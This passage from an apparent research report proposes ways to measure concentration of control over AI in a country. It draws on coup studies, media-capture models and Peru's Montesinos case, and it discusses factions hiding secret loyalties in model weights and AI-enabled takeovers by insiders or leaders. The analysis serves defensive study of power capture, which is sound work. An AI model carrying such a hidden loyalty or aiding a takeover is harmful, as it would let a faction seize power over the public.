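Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Using all four makes it easier to move work between suppliers, since software written for one kind of chip often needs changes before it runs well on another.

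Whether several suppliers make a developer safer depends on how many it can lose and still keep running. If it has three, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, the calculation is the same as for three developers. The risk that captured suppliers could stop the developer is 0.0125 per cent if it needs only one supplier, 0.73 per cent if it needs two, and 14.3 per cent if it needs all three. The last figure is nearly three times the 5 per cent risk with a single supplier.

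Spare capacity therefore matters more than the number of contracts. A developer that uses every chip it can get loses some work whenever a supplier leaves, though it may be able to keep its most important models running by pausing research. Morningstar's analyst thinks Anthropic has more room for error than smaller laboratories because it uses several suppliers, but warns that contracted capacity is different from capacity that already has power and permits. A measurer should count only machines that could take over the work before the faction finished.

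The backup suppliers must also be independent of each other. If all three depended on Nvidia for replacement parts or obeyed the same government, a single event could cut off all of them. A 2 per cent chance of such an event would raise the chance of losing all three from 0.0125 per cent to about 2 per cent. Renting from a company abroad might reduce dependence on one government, but it would give another government the power to interfere.

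More suppliers can also make a model easier to steal. If each of the three stored a complete copy of the weights that its staff could read, the faction would need only one supplier, and its chance of getting a copy would be 14.3 per cent. Encryption and strict access rules could reduce this risk. Anyone measuring dependence should therefore report separate results for cutting off a developer and for inspecting its models, because adding a supplier can make the first harder and the second easier.

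### Using a published map of the industry

Cen and colleagues provide a useful starting point for a graph like this. After they remove rarely mentioned organisations and unclear records, their network has 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links. Each link has a date, a type, such as investment or the supply of goods, and usually a direction. But the types do not show whether a supplier can cut off, inspect, seize or direct anything, so the measurer has to add labels for these powers from contracts and laws.

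They also used software to find clusters of organisations that have many of the same connections. OpenAI is in a cluster with Microsoft, Oracle, AMD and the investor SoftBank. Anthropic is in one with Amazon, Palantir and the US federal agencies. Google, Nvidia and Meta are in other clusters.

The clusters reflect how often public documents connect organisations, which doesn't establish that any member of a cluster controls the others. Treating every cluster as a single actor would therefore be a mistake. The clusters can also separate companies with important ties. Google and Anthropic are in different clusters, even though Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and documents link the two in 44 different months. About 55 per cent of all links run between clusters.

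These connections between clusters may be more useful for finding common channels. In the compute part of the network, Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, and AMD has the second most, with 48. Nvidia is therefore an obvious candidate for closer study, though the count does not measure how badly each organisation would suffer without Nvidia.

The data have gaps because the search missed private deals, favoured large model developers and used English-language results from a single location. About 80 per cent of the links for a given month appear in only one document. When Cen and colleagues reviewed 50 relationships by hand, they confirmed every detail of 45, could not check four and found one with the wrong status.

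Old descriptions can also be misleading. One record lists Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while an article from April 2026 reports that their partnership is no longer exclusive. A measurer should confirm every link that affects the result and not assume that two organisations are independent because the dataset shows no connection between them. Missing links usually make a country appear to have more independent actors than it does.

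### One model in many agencies

A government can buy AI from several companies and still depend on one model. In Cen and colleagues' dataset, OpenAI supplies its models to Microsoft and IBM and also offers them through Google Cloud. If one agency bought from OpenAI, another from Microsoft and a third from IBM, they might appear to have three suppliers. But if all three agencies used the same OpenAI model, anyone who altered it could affect them all.

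This is why the number of distinct models matters as well as the number of firms. The table assumes that 20 agencies use AI and that each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of capture. It shows how the risk changes if the agencies all share one model, are split equally among five, or each use a different one.

| Distinct models | Faction needs any one agency | Faction needs at least ten agencies |
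|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 64.2% | About 1 in 90 million |

Using several models protects a government well against a faction that needs to control many agencies at once. It makes the government more vulnerable if one agency is enough, for example because that agency holds everyone's tax records or commands the armed drones. The most sensitive agencies therefore need better protection for their own models, whatever the others use.

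Two products with different names may count as one model. A developer may adapt a single set of weights for several customers, or train a new model on the outputs of an older one. In either case, a hidden loyalty might carry over. A practical rule is to treat two systems as one if a single change could affect both. A change to the system prompt could affect systems that share the same instructions, while a change during training could affect systems built from the same weights or trained on one another's outputs.

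The right count also depends on who makes the change. If a company trains two models separately, an engineer who can alter only one training run might compromise one model, but a chief executive who directs both teams could compromise both, so the two models would count as one. The measurer should therefore record both the underlying model and its developer for each agency.

Keeping a copy of the weights on a government server provides some protection, because later changes do not reach that copy until the agency installs them. One agency could test each update while other agencies kept using the old version. But if somebody built a secret loyalty into the weights before the government received them, every copy would have it.

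## Whether firms, agencies or individuals best predict capture

A country can have several AI developers, several security agencies that use their models, and one person who can give orders to nearly all of them. Judging how safe that country is requires knowing whether the number of firms, agencies or individuals in control best predicts capture. The table shows three fictional countries in which these counts indicate different levels of concentration.

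| Country | Developers | Separate security agencies | People a faction must win over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 |

In Country A, a nine-member board controls the only developer, so a faction needs five directors to control it. In Country B, a single ministry under a nine-member council runs all the AI that the police and armed forces use. In Country C, the president can dismiss the heads of all four agencies, and his family controls three of the five developers.

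According to the *firm hypothesis*, the number of developers best predicts capture, so Country A would be in the most danger. According to the *agency hypothesis*, the best predictor is the number of public bodies, such as an army or an intelligence service, that can use AI without each other's permission, so Country B would be in the most danger. According to the *individual hypothesis*, the best predictor is the number of people a faction must win over, so Country C would be in the most danger.

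With no AI-enabled coup to check these rankings against, the nearest evidence comes from research on military coups, dictatorships and the press.

### Rival armed forces

Some rulers divide their armed forces so that no single commander can easily seize power. They may set up a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside the army's chain of command. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*, and it is the closest thing to a test of the agency hypothesis.

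In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue that such divisions make armies fight worse. They measure the divisions with the effective number of ground forces, which they calculate from shares of personnel in the same way as the effective number of developers. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster explain in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* that the measure covers every organisation able to fight on the ground and counts regular troops and active reserves. For example, an army of 100,000, a militarised police force of 70,000 and a guard of 30,000 have shares of 50, 35 and 15 per cent, which gives an effective number of 2.5.

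Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found that between 1975 and 1999 coup attempts became less likely as a country's forces were divided, up to about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk could rise again. They did not find good evidence of the same pattern in whether attempts succeeded.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found nearly the reverse. In her data, rival forces made coup attempts more likely to fail but not less common, and creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, judged that counterbalancing worked in a global sample from 1961 to 2000, though the effective number of ground forces had no clear effect on its own. These researchers count forces differently and cover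 different years, so we can conclude only that the number of rival forces probably matters in some way.

A new force could raise or lower the total risk of a successful coup. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of an attempt each year and half of attempts succeed. The yearly risk of a successful coup is then 2 per cent. If a new force raises the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent and cuts the success rate to 30 per cent, the risk falls to 1.8 per cent. If it cuts the success rate only to 40 per cent, the risk rises to 2.4 per cent.

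It is also hard to tell whether new forces cause coup attempts or rulers create new forces because they expect a coup attempt. De Bruin says she cannot rule out the second explanation. One reason to take it seriously is that Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, using data on 145 countries from 1976 to 2005, found that countries with a history of coups tend to copy each other's counterbalancing. A high number of rival forces may therefore partly reflect a danger that already existed.

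De Bruin's case studies help explain why rival forces can defeat a coup. She examined 16 attempts, 12 of which failed. Plotters had some trouble coordinating across separate forces, but the bigger obstacle was that some soldiers had a reason to fight back. Members of a presidential guard, for instance, might expect a new regime to disband their unit.

AI could weaken this protection because robots have no careers to lose. A second AI-equipped force would help only if its commanders wanted to resist and its machines obeyed them.

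The effective number would need to change too, because it counts only personnel. Suppose an army has 90,000 soldiers, and a presidential guard has 10,000 people and 90,000 robots. Counting only people gives an effective number of 1.2. Counting each robot as a soldier gives 2.0 and makes the guard slightly larger than the army. If one developer could secretly redirect the AI in both forces, the true number might be one.

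### Rule by one person

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *How Dictatorships Work*, measure *personalism*, which is how far a dictator has gathered power into his own hands at the expense of his party and army. Their data cover dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. Their index combines eight indicators, including whether the leader controls senior appointments, runs the security services himself, and has created armed units loyal to him. Personalist dictatorships are more likely than others to end violently and less likely to be followed by democracy.

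This supports the individual hypothesis only indirectly, because the countries were already dictatorships and a high score partly reflects a capture that has already happened. The index may be more useful as a yearly warning. In an executive coup, a leader might take over appointments one year and the security services the next, and the score would rise before he had removed every limit on his power.

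A presidential guard can make a country look safer on one measure and more dangerous on another. It raises the effective number of forces, so power looks less concentrated, but it also raises the personalism score because the guard answers to the leader. Both scores can be right, because the guard protects the president from the army and may also help him take power from everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that what happens to one person, the leader, affects whether a coup succeeds. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters were more likely to succeed when they captured the leader, and that leaders with a presidential guard were less likely to be caught. But plotters who are already winning can probably reach the leader more easily, so the capture may not have caused their success.

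A measurer could adapt some of the personalism indicators to AI developers by asking, for example, whether the chief executive chooses the directors who are supposed to supervise him, and whether he has set up a technical team that reports only to him. No study has shown that the answers predict misuse, but they are easier to find out than his intentions.

### Why silencing the press can be expensive

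The best theoretical argument for counting firms comes from research on newspapers and television. *Handcuffs for the grabbing hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a leader who wants to hide evidence of wrongdoing until after an election.

Suppose *n* media outlets all have the evidence. The outlets that publish the story share equally an audience worth *a*. The leader gains *r* from staying in office and can privately offer each outlet a bribe. Laws and the risk of prosecution make bribery inefficient, so it costs the leader τ dollars to give an outlet one dollar of benefit.

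Each outlet's price is *a*, the value of the entire audience, rather than *a*/*n*, its share if everybody publishes. Voters learn the truth if even one outlet publishes, so the leader has no reason to pay anyone unless all the outlets accept. An outlet that receives an offer can therefore expect the others to stay silent. If it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will get the entire audience. Silencing all the outlets costs the leader *n*τ*a*. The leader buys their silence if *n* is no greater than *r* ÷ (τ*a*), and otherwise the press stays free.

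For example, suppose *r* is $90 million, *a* is $10 million and τ is 2. The leader will pay the $80 million it costs to silence four outlets, but not the $100 million it costs to silence five, because that is more than the office is worth to him. If each outlet had settled for its ordinary share of the audience, silencing them all would have cost $20 million, however many there were.

Besley and Prat also consider outlets with different reporting budgets. In that version, the leader needs to bribe only the outlets that find the evidence, so extra outlets with no investigative reporters add little protection. Small AI developers that could never detect a secret loyalty in another company's model would also add little protection.

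In another version, new outlets can enter the market if they pay a fixed cost. High entry costs make capture easier by keeping the number of outlets down. But bribes can also attract outlets that the audience alone would not support, so a captured press may have more outlets than a free one would. Similarly, if several of a country's AI developers survive only on government contracts, counting them would make the country look safer from capture than it is.

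Besley and Prat compared 88 countries to test the model. They called newspaper ownership concentrated if the five largest papers had more than 75 per cent of the market. The chief executive, usually a president or prime minister, had been in office for an average of 10.8 years in countries with concentrated ownership and 5.3 years elsewhere. The difference of 5.5 years has a standard error of 1.8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Corruption was also 1.16 points higher on a seven-point scale in countries with concentrated ownership, slightly more than the gap between the United States and Peru.

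In countries where the state owned at least 30 per cent of the leading newspapers, leaders stayed in office 7.2 years longer, an even larger gap. But the margins of error are too wide to show whether state ownership or concentration matters more. Besley and Prat don't claim that either causes long rule. Long rule could also lead to both, since a leader who stays in office for twelve years has time to buy newspapers or close them.

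### What Montesinos paid

In the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service and, in practice, much of its government under President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners, kept their receipts and filmed many of the meetings. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), McMillan and Zoido used these records to compare how much he paid each group between 1998 and 2000.

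| Who Montesinos bribed | How many he needed | Usual monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | 10 of 69 for a majority | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000, a rough estimate |
| Television owners | Every widely watched channel | $500,000–1.5 million at the three best-paid channels | Over $3 million |

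The prices fit Besley and Prat's reasoning. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and five more to stay in the opposition as informants. If one politician asked for too much, Montesinos could approach another. He couldn't substitute one main television channel for another, because any of them could broadcast a scandal to the whole country.

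Television owners were also rich, so a bribe the size of a judge's might not have interested them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this fully explains the difference in bribes, because the channels were heavily in debt. They also argue that television helps citizens act together, because people are more willing to protest if they know that everyone else has seen the same evidence.

One owner, Baruch Ivcher, said he turned down $19 million to let the government control his channel's news. In 1997 the government revoked his Peruvian citizenship, and foreigners could not own television channels. A friendly judge then gave control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. The number of channels stayed the same, but the government replaced the person in charge of one of them. This supports the hypothesis that individuals best predict capture, although Montesinos needed a government ministry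 and a court to remove Ivcher.

Montesinos had not bought off Channel N, a small cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, whose owners also ran a respected newspaper. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a video of Montesinos bribing a politician, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The larger channels soon broadcast it too, despite his threats, and the government collapsed. A concentration index based on audience shares would have given Channel N almost no weight.

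Independence alone was not enough to bring down the government, which several newspapers and magazines had criticised for years. Channel N had the same freedom to report, but it also had video evidence that was difficult to deny.

Peru also shows why counting agencies can be misleading. Montesinos was formally an adviser whom President Fujimori could dismiss, but his recordings could have destroyed Fujimori, so dismissing him was dangerous. A count based only on the organisation chart would have missed that Montesinos held power independently of the president.

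### Whether AI companies are like television channels

A faction can usually replace a developer that refuses to help it, which makes the developer more like a Peruvian politician than a television channel. The Pentagon, for example, could go to another supplier when Anthropic refused its terms. If developers can only refuse, having more of them gives the faction more possible sellers. But a developer that can prove what the faction is doing resembles Channel N, and the faction must silence every developer of this kind, so each additional one makes its task harder. The firm hypothesis therefore depends heavily on whether developers can expose a faction or only refuse to work with it.

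Unlike most newspapers, AI companies also sell to the government. A newspaper gains readers when it publishes a scandal, but a developer that accuses the government may lose contracts, so Besley and Prat's *a* could be close to zero or negative. A government can also reward a developer through an ordinary contract, which lowers τ. In the earlier example, if τ falls from 2 to 1, silencing five firms costs $50 million instead of $100 million, and it takes ten firms to make capture too expensive.

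Capture can also be secret. In the media-capture model, every outlet has the evidence, and the leader has to stop them from publishing it. If an executive hides a loyalty in his own company's AI model, the other developers may have nothing to publish. Having four rivals doesn't help unless they can test the AI model and recognise the hidden loyalty.

Finally, exposure works only if the faction still needs other people. The video broadcast in Peru mattered because Fujimori's government depended on politicians, officers and the public. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a faction might survive a similar scandal. The press model and the evidence from Peru are therefore more relevant to the next few years than to a time when a government can run on AI with very few staff.

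### Matching the level to the faction

If the faction is a head of state's circle, the most useful measure is the number of people the leader needs but cannot replace. This excludes agency heads he can dismiss. The number of developers also matters, but only to the extent that they can expose him or leave him without a capable model.

A company leader already controls one developer. If he acts openly, the main obstacle is other developers that have comparable systems and would use them against him, so the firm count is the best guide. If he acts secretly, the number of people inside the company who could notice and stop him matters more. The agency count measures how many parts of the government he could reach by selling them a compromised model.

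The agency count is most useful for assessing the risk of capture by officers, because a coup can fail when another armed force resists. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied the Middle East and North Africa and found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior or lower-ranking officers are plotting it. With military AI, a general might be able to order a whole service's systems into action, while a junior officer with administrator access might be able to alter those systems without the authority to command them. Anyone measuring concentration should therefore count both the separate commands and the people with administrator access.

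Some factions include firms, agencies and individuals. Montesinos worked for a president, ran an agency and bought companies. McMillan and Zoido argue that his captures reinforced one another. For example, control of the courts helped him take Ivcher's channel, and control of television made it hard for honest judges to expose corrupt ones.

Counting individuals seems the best starting point because it shows when several firms or agencies answer to the same person. The case for this rests more on logic than on data. The coup studies provide better statistical evidence for counting agencies, but they cover forces that depended on human soldiers.

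### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

Researchers could begin by asking experts to compare fictional countries. Each country would have either one or five developers, one or five agencies, and one or five people a faction must win over. That gives eight countries and 28 pairs. For each pair, an expert would say which country a particular faction is more likely to capture within ten years.

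If 100 experts each judged ten random pairs, about 570 of the 1,000 comparisons would involve countries with different numbers of developers. The margin of error on how often experts chose the country with one developer would be about 4 percentage points if the answers were independent, but it would be larger in practice because each expert would answer ten times. Researchers should also vary the faction at random. If the argument above is right, the number of people should matter most when the faction is a head of state, and the number of agencies should matter most when it is a group of officers.

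Such a survey would measure opinions, and the experts may all have read the same few reports. It could still usefully show whether coup researchers and AI engineers disagree, and about which cases.

Simulations could show which assumptions make each hypothesis true. Suppose a faction needs one developer's help and approaches them one at a time. Each developer has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, a 70 per cent chance of refusing quietly and a 10 per cent chance of exposing the faction. Once one agrees, each of the others has a further chance of discovering and proving what is happening. The table shows the faction's chance of success for two values of this further chance.

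| Developers | 5% chance that each rival finds proof | 20% chance that each rival finds proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 28% |
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 41% | 9% |

In the simulation, ten developers are about twice as dangerous as one if rivals rarely find proof of tampering, but less than half as dangerous if they find it more often. The simulation doesn't show which case is realistic, so researchers should measure how well developers can detect tampering in each other's models. They could hide a harmless loyalty in a test model and ask several teams to find it.

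Researchers could also have people play developers, officials and plotters in a game for real money. In some rounds the plotters would need only one developer's cooperation, while in others they would need every developer to stay silent. If Besley and Prat are right, the plotters should have to offer each developer much more when they need everyone's silence. Players risking a small prize may behave differently from executives risking prison, so the pattern of offers across rounds would be more informative than their size.

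The most direct evidence would come from recording real attempts to pressure developers. De Bruin's dataset on security forces, presented in *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021), is a useful model. It covers 1960 to 2010 and, as she told Duck of Minerva in *6+1 Questions* (2021), draws on more than 2,200 sources for 110 countries. A similar dataset for AI would record who applied the pressure, what they wanted, what they threatened or offered, and whether the developer complied. Researchers should count the country's developers, agencies and controllers before they look at how each case ended.

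Testing whether developers refuse improper demands more often in countries with many developers would take many cases. If they refused 50 per cent of such demands in those countries and 30 per cent elsewhere, a study would need about 90 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is only one case, and lawyers would disagree about whether the demand was improper.

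The cases that become public are also unusual. Besley and Prat point out that a country without scandals may have either a very independent press, which deters wrongdoing, or a very obedient one, which hides it. Likewise, a country with no recorded pressure on developers could be safe or completely captured. Researchers could learn more from a random sample of government contracts, including those that caused no dispute, and from interviews with former staff several years later.

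The dataset should record changes in concentration as well as its level. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes a student project that covered 150 countries over four decades and found that rapid political and economic shifts predicted coups more reliably than long-run conditions alone. A country that goes from five controllers to two in a year may be in more danger than one that has had two for decades.

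Changes of ownership could provide a cleaner comparison. If an owner merges two developers he already controls, the number of firms falls but the number of controllers does not. The reverse happens if he buys a developer from somebody else and keeps it as a separate company. If developers became more willing to accept improper demands after such purchases but not after such mergers, that would favour the individual hypothesis over the firm hypothesis.

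## Combining the numbers into a national profile

Until somebody runs tests like these, nobody has a good basis for deciding how much weight to give each count. Researchers can still report the counts side by side, with a range, a date and a source for each.

### The American profile

The table below assumes that a faction wants to direct a majority of the five developers' compute. For the veto count, the action is the president's order to run a language model over records about people inside the country.

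The facts about who controls each company are firmer than the compute estimates. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share offering, confirms that Musk can elect a majority of the board through his Class B shares alone. Fortune (2026) points out that only Class B holders can vote to remove him, so he can't be removed unless he votes for it.

| Measure | Best figure | Range | Date of the data | Basis |
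|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that can train a frontier model | 5 | 4–8 | Mid-2025 to early 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Effective number of developers, by compute | 4.5 | 3.6–4.9 | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Minimum capture set | 2 developers | 2–3 | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Ultimate controllers a faction must win over | 4 people | 3–6 | Votes 2025–2026, compute December 2025 | Financial Express, SpaceX, company proxy statements |
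| Vetoes over the surveillance order | 0 | 0–2 | November 2026 | Laws and court rulings |
| Suppliers that could together cut off most of the compute | 3 companies | 2–3 | December 2025 | Epoch AI |

The number of controllers is a range because the compute estimates are uncertain. If Google DeepMind's true compute is near the top of Epoch's range, Page, Brin and Zuckerberg could be enough. If the founders' three developers have less than half the compute between them, the faction might need Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and three of Anthropic's trustees.

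The last row accounts for dependence only for cutting developers off, so it does not replace the minimum capture set. An analyst who thinks one developer is enough for capture should publish a second table with a 1 in both the third and fourth rows.

### A fragile state

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute used to develop and run frontier AI, according to figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity*. Almost every other state gets frontier AI through cloud services and APIs. Many national profiles would therefore look more like the next example, which describes an invented country.

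The government owns the only large data centre, which has 4,000 H100e. Ministries also buy access to a closed model from a foreign company, which uses roughly 1,000 H100e abroad to serve them. No other foreign company has a licence to sell frontier AI to the country, and no open-weight model is good enough for the surveillance order. The president appoints the head of the data centre and can dismiss judges. All ministries connect to both systems through one state-owned network.

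| Measure | Best figure | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors that can run a capable model | 2 | 1–2 | The foreign company may leave |
| Effective number, by compute | 1.5 | 1.2–1.8 | The foreign company's compute could be 500 to 2,000 H100e |
| Minimum capture set | 1 | 1 | The data centre has most of the compute |
| Ultimate controllers a faction must win over | 1 | 1 | The president controls the data centre |
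| Vetoes over the surveillance order | 1 | 0–1 | The foreign company can refuse until an open-weight model is good enough |
| Actors that could cut off most of the compute | 1 | 1 | The state network carries everything |

The first row counts who can run a model, since nobody in the country can train one. The foreign company's veto protects people from their own government, but it can also weaken the country's cyber defence. *Sovereign by necessity* warns that a state can lose access to frontier AI while attackers still have systems nearly as good.

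### A table or a single score

Governments and journalists often want a single number. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) sets out ten steps for producing one, which include defining the concept, choosing data, filling gaps, weighting, testing and presenting the result. A single score is easier to follow over time than many separate figures, but it can hide a serious weakness, and governments may dispute the weights.

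The simplest rule is to average the levels. In the previous section's fictional countries, Country A had one developer, four agencies and five people to win over, while Country C had five developers, four agencies and one person to win over. Both average 3.3, because Country C's five developers raise its average enough to hide the fact that one man there can command nearly everything.

Using the lowest level as the national score would reveal him, since Country C would score 1. But Country A would also score 1, as would Country B, with its single agency. The score would reflect only the level of each country's weakest point and leave out everything else, including the kind of weakness.

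The two rules can also rank countries in opposite orders, as they do for the two profiles above.

| Rule | United States | Fragile state | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six rows | 3.1 | 1.2 | United States |
| Lowest row | 0 | 1 | Fragile state |

The lowest row ranks the fragile state as safer, which seems absurd but is reasonable for this one action. With the 80 per cent chance of refusal used earlier, the American president finds a willing developer about two times in three, while the other president can ask only one company and succeeds one time in five. The average gives the better ranking for a faction that wants to direct most of the country's compute, because the fragile state's president already does so and an American faction would need two developers.

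Using the lowest figure makes sense when each row describes a separate way to succeed, because the faction can choose the easiest. It makes less sense when the faction needs something from several rows at once. For example, no one can veto an American president's purchase of a model, but he still needs a developer to sell it to him.

OECD describes a compromise, the *geometric mean*, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, so one high score no longer makes up for three low ones. However, a single zero makes the whole result zero. The American profile's geometric mean is 0 because its veto count is 0. If the surveillance needed wiretaps, the count would be 1 and the mean would rise to about 2.9, well above the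 fragile state's 1.2.

### Weights and sensitivity

Averaging the six rows gives each the same weight, which is also a choice. The OECD calls weights value judgements and warns that including closely related indicators can count the same thing twice. The first three rows all describe developers, so developers get half the total weight. Averaging those three rows first, and then weighting developers, controllers, vetoes and suppliers equally, lowers the American score from 3.1 to 2.7.

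The choice of weights can change a country's rank by many places. The OECD tried five weighting methods on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure, using data for 23 countries. Norway came fifth under one method and sixteenth under another, but Finland was first, or tied for first, under all five.

Before combining indicators with different units, a measurer also has to convert them to a common scale. A popular method, *min-max*, gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1 on each indicator. With only two countries, this makes a gap of one veto count as much as a gap of three controllers. Each of our two countries would then have at least one 0, so both would score 0 under the lowest-row rule and appear equally safe.

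OECD recommends testing a score by varying the indicators, data, scales, weights and method of combination. For the two profiles, a short version of the test would go like this:

1. Move every American figure to the bottom of its range and then to the top. The average goes from 2.4 to 4.5, and about a third of that spread comes from the choice of which developers to list.
2. Raise the weight on vetoes while keeping the other five rows equal to each other. The fragile state overtakes the United States only when vetoes have about 70 per cent of the weight.
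3. Switch from the average to the lowest row. The ranking reverses at once.
4. Set the fragile state's vetoes to 0, as they would be if a good enough open-weight model appeared. The lowest-row rule then gives a tie.

The averaged ranking therefore stays the same under most changes in the weights, but it changes under a different rule for combining the rows. The best rule depends on what the faction needs, so the table should be the main result. If someone insists on a single score, the lowest row is a better warning than the average, provided that the row's name and the average appear next to it.

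### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim and colleagues propose a much broader measure. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl in treating power as a relationship between two actors. An actor's *bases* are the resources it can draw on, and its *means* are the ways it uses them to influence another actor. *Scope* covers which of the other actor's decisions it can affect, and *degree* is how much it changes the probability of each. The measure also includes the cost of the influence to each side.

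The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this scheme quite well. The department's bases were its contracts and legal powers, and its means was the supply-chain designation. The scope was Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. The degree was low because Anthropic kept those limits, though by its own account the dispute cost it billions of dollars. An index based on compute would not have measured any of this.

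Kim and colleagues describe the second actor's cost inconsistently, as the cost of complying in one place and the cost of refusing in another. For capture, these should be separate entries, because a company that could comply at little cost might be ruined by refusing.

The index does not exist yet. Kim and colleagues worked on the first of the OECD's ten steps, the theoretical framework, and left the indicators, data sources and weights for later. They recommend a *Delphi* process, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until the responses stabilise. The experts would come from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They would also decide how to handle missing data and who should publish the index.

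Recording each actor's influence on every other actor would take a lot of work. Twenty actors form 380 pairs when each direction is counted separately, and six dimensions per pair would require 2,280 entries. The OECD warns that experts may struggle to give consistent answers when asked to divide a fixed number of points among more than 10 to 12 indicators.

The proposed starting groups are academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These are too broad for measuring capture, because a president and a judge who could stop him would both belong to "government". Kim and colleagues expect the final version to use finer divisions. Labelling each arrow in the graph of suppliers and developers with how likely a threat is to change the recipient's behaviour could already improve the graph by applying their idea of degree.

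*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports ratings from a Delphi panel of 272 experts, who judged how severe various AI risks would be, including the centralisation of power, and how likely each was to cause catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The ratings measure how worried the experts were, not how many people control AI in a particular country. The definition of centralisation also included the unfair distribution of benefits, so an expert worried mainly about inequality could give the same rating as one worried about coups.

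### Adding concentration to a coup forecast

Researchers who forecast coups often fit a statistical model to *country-years*, each of which is one country observed for one year. They could add AI concentration as another variable, but its effect probably depends on the country's institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is automatically safe, because the result depends on things like accountability and limits on the powerful. A model can allow for this with an *interaction term*, which multiplies two variables together:

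log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bC* + *cX* + *dCX*

Here *p* is the chance of a coup attempt during the year. *C* is the concentration of control over AI, from 0 (widely spread) to 1 (held by one person). *X* is the strength of the constraints on the executive, also from 0 to 1. If *d* is negative, concentration matters less where constraints are strong. The next table uses invented values of −4.6 for *a*, 1.5 for *b*, −1 for *c* and −1.2 for *d*.

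| Control over AI | No constraints | Strong constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Widely spread | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| One controller | 4.3% | 0.5% |

Henisz's index could supply *X* for most countries, though it barely changes for the United States.

The model should use the previous year's concentration. If soldiers seize power in March and take over every data centre by June, the December figure will be high because of the coup. A one-year lag avoids treating this effect of the coup as a cause. The lag doesn't help if a leader who expects a coup takes control of the data centres beforehand. De Bruin had the same difficulty with new security forces.

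The bigger problem is the lack of historical data. Epoch AI's estimates for the frontier developers cover the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which gives three observations for the United States, none with a coup. Even if the measure covered 190 countries and coup attempts occurred in 2 per cent of country-years, there would be only about four attempts a year. An old rule of thumb is to have ten events for every coefficient in a model like this. A model with the three AI and constraint terms, plus five more for factors such as income and past coups, would need 80 attempts, or about 21 years of data. Most of those attempts would probably still be ordinary coups by soldiers.

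The forecaster also has to decide which events to predict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes takeovers of military AI by a foreign enemy, by people at the companies that build it, and by leaders already in office, which it calls "self-coups". Many coup datasets record only attempts to remove the sitting leader, so they leave out self-coups. Combining the three types of takeover could hide real effects. For example, a new developer might raise the risk from company insiders by one percentage point and lower the risk of a self-coup by the same amount, and a model of the combined risk would show no effect.

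For now, a forecaster could set the AI coefficients by expert judgement and publish each forecast with and without the AI terms. Comparing both versions with what happened would eventually show whether those terms made the forecasts more accurate.

### Signs that a profile is misleading

Old data is the easiest problem to spot. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled during 2025, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If OpenAI's compute tripled in 2026 and everyone else's doubled, the effective number of developers would fall from 4.5 to 4.0. The four founders' share would drop from 52 to 46 per cent, so a faction would need about six people for a majority instead of four. The profile would then show control becoming more concentrated among developers but less concentrated among people, although nobody had gained or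 lost control of a company. A measurer should recalculate both rows at least once a year and whenever a large company changes hands.

A government might also divide organisations on paper to look less concentrated. If the fragile state split its data centre into four companies with 1,000 H100e each, the first row would rise from 2 to 5, the effective number from 1.5 to 5 and the minimum capture set from 1 to 3. Its average would rise from 1.2 to 2.7. The president would appoint all four heads, so the controller row would still be 1. A jump in the number of firms with no change in the number of controllers is a reason to check who can dismiss the firms' heads.

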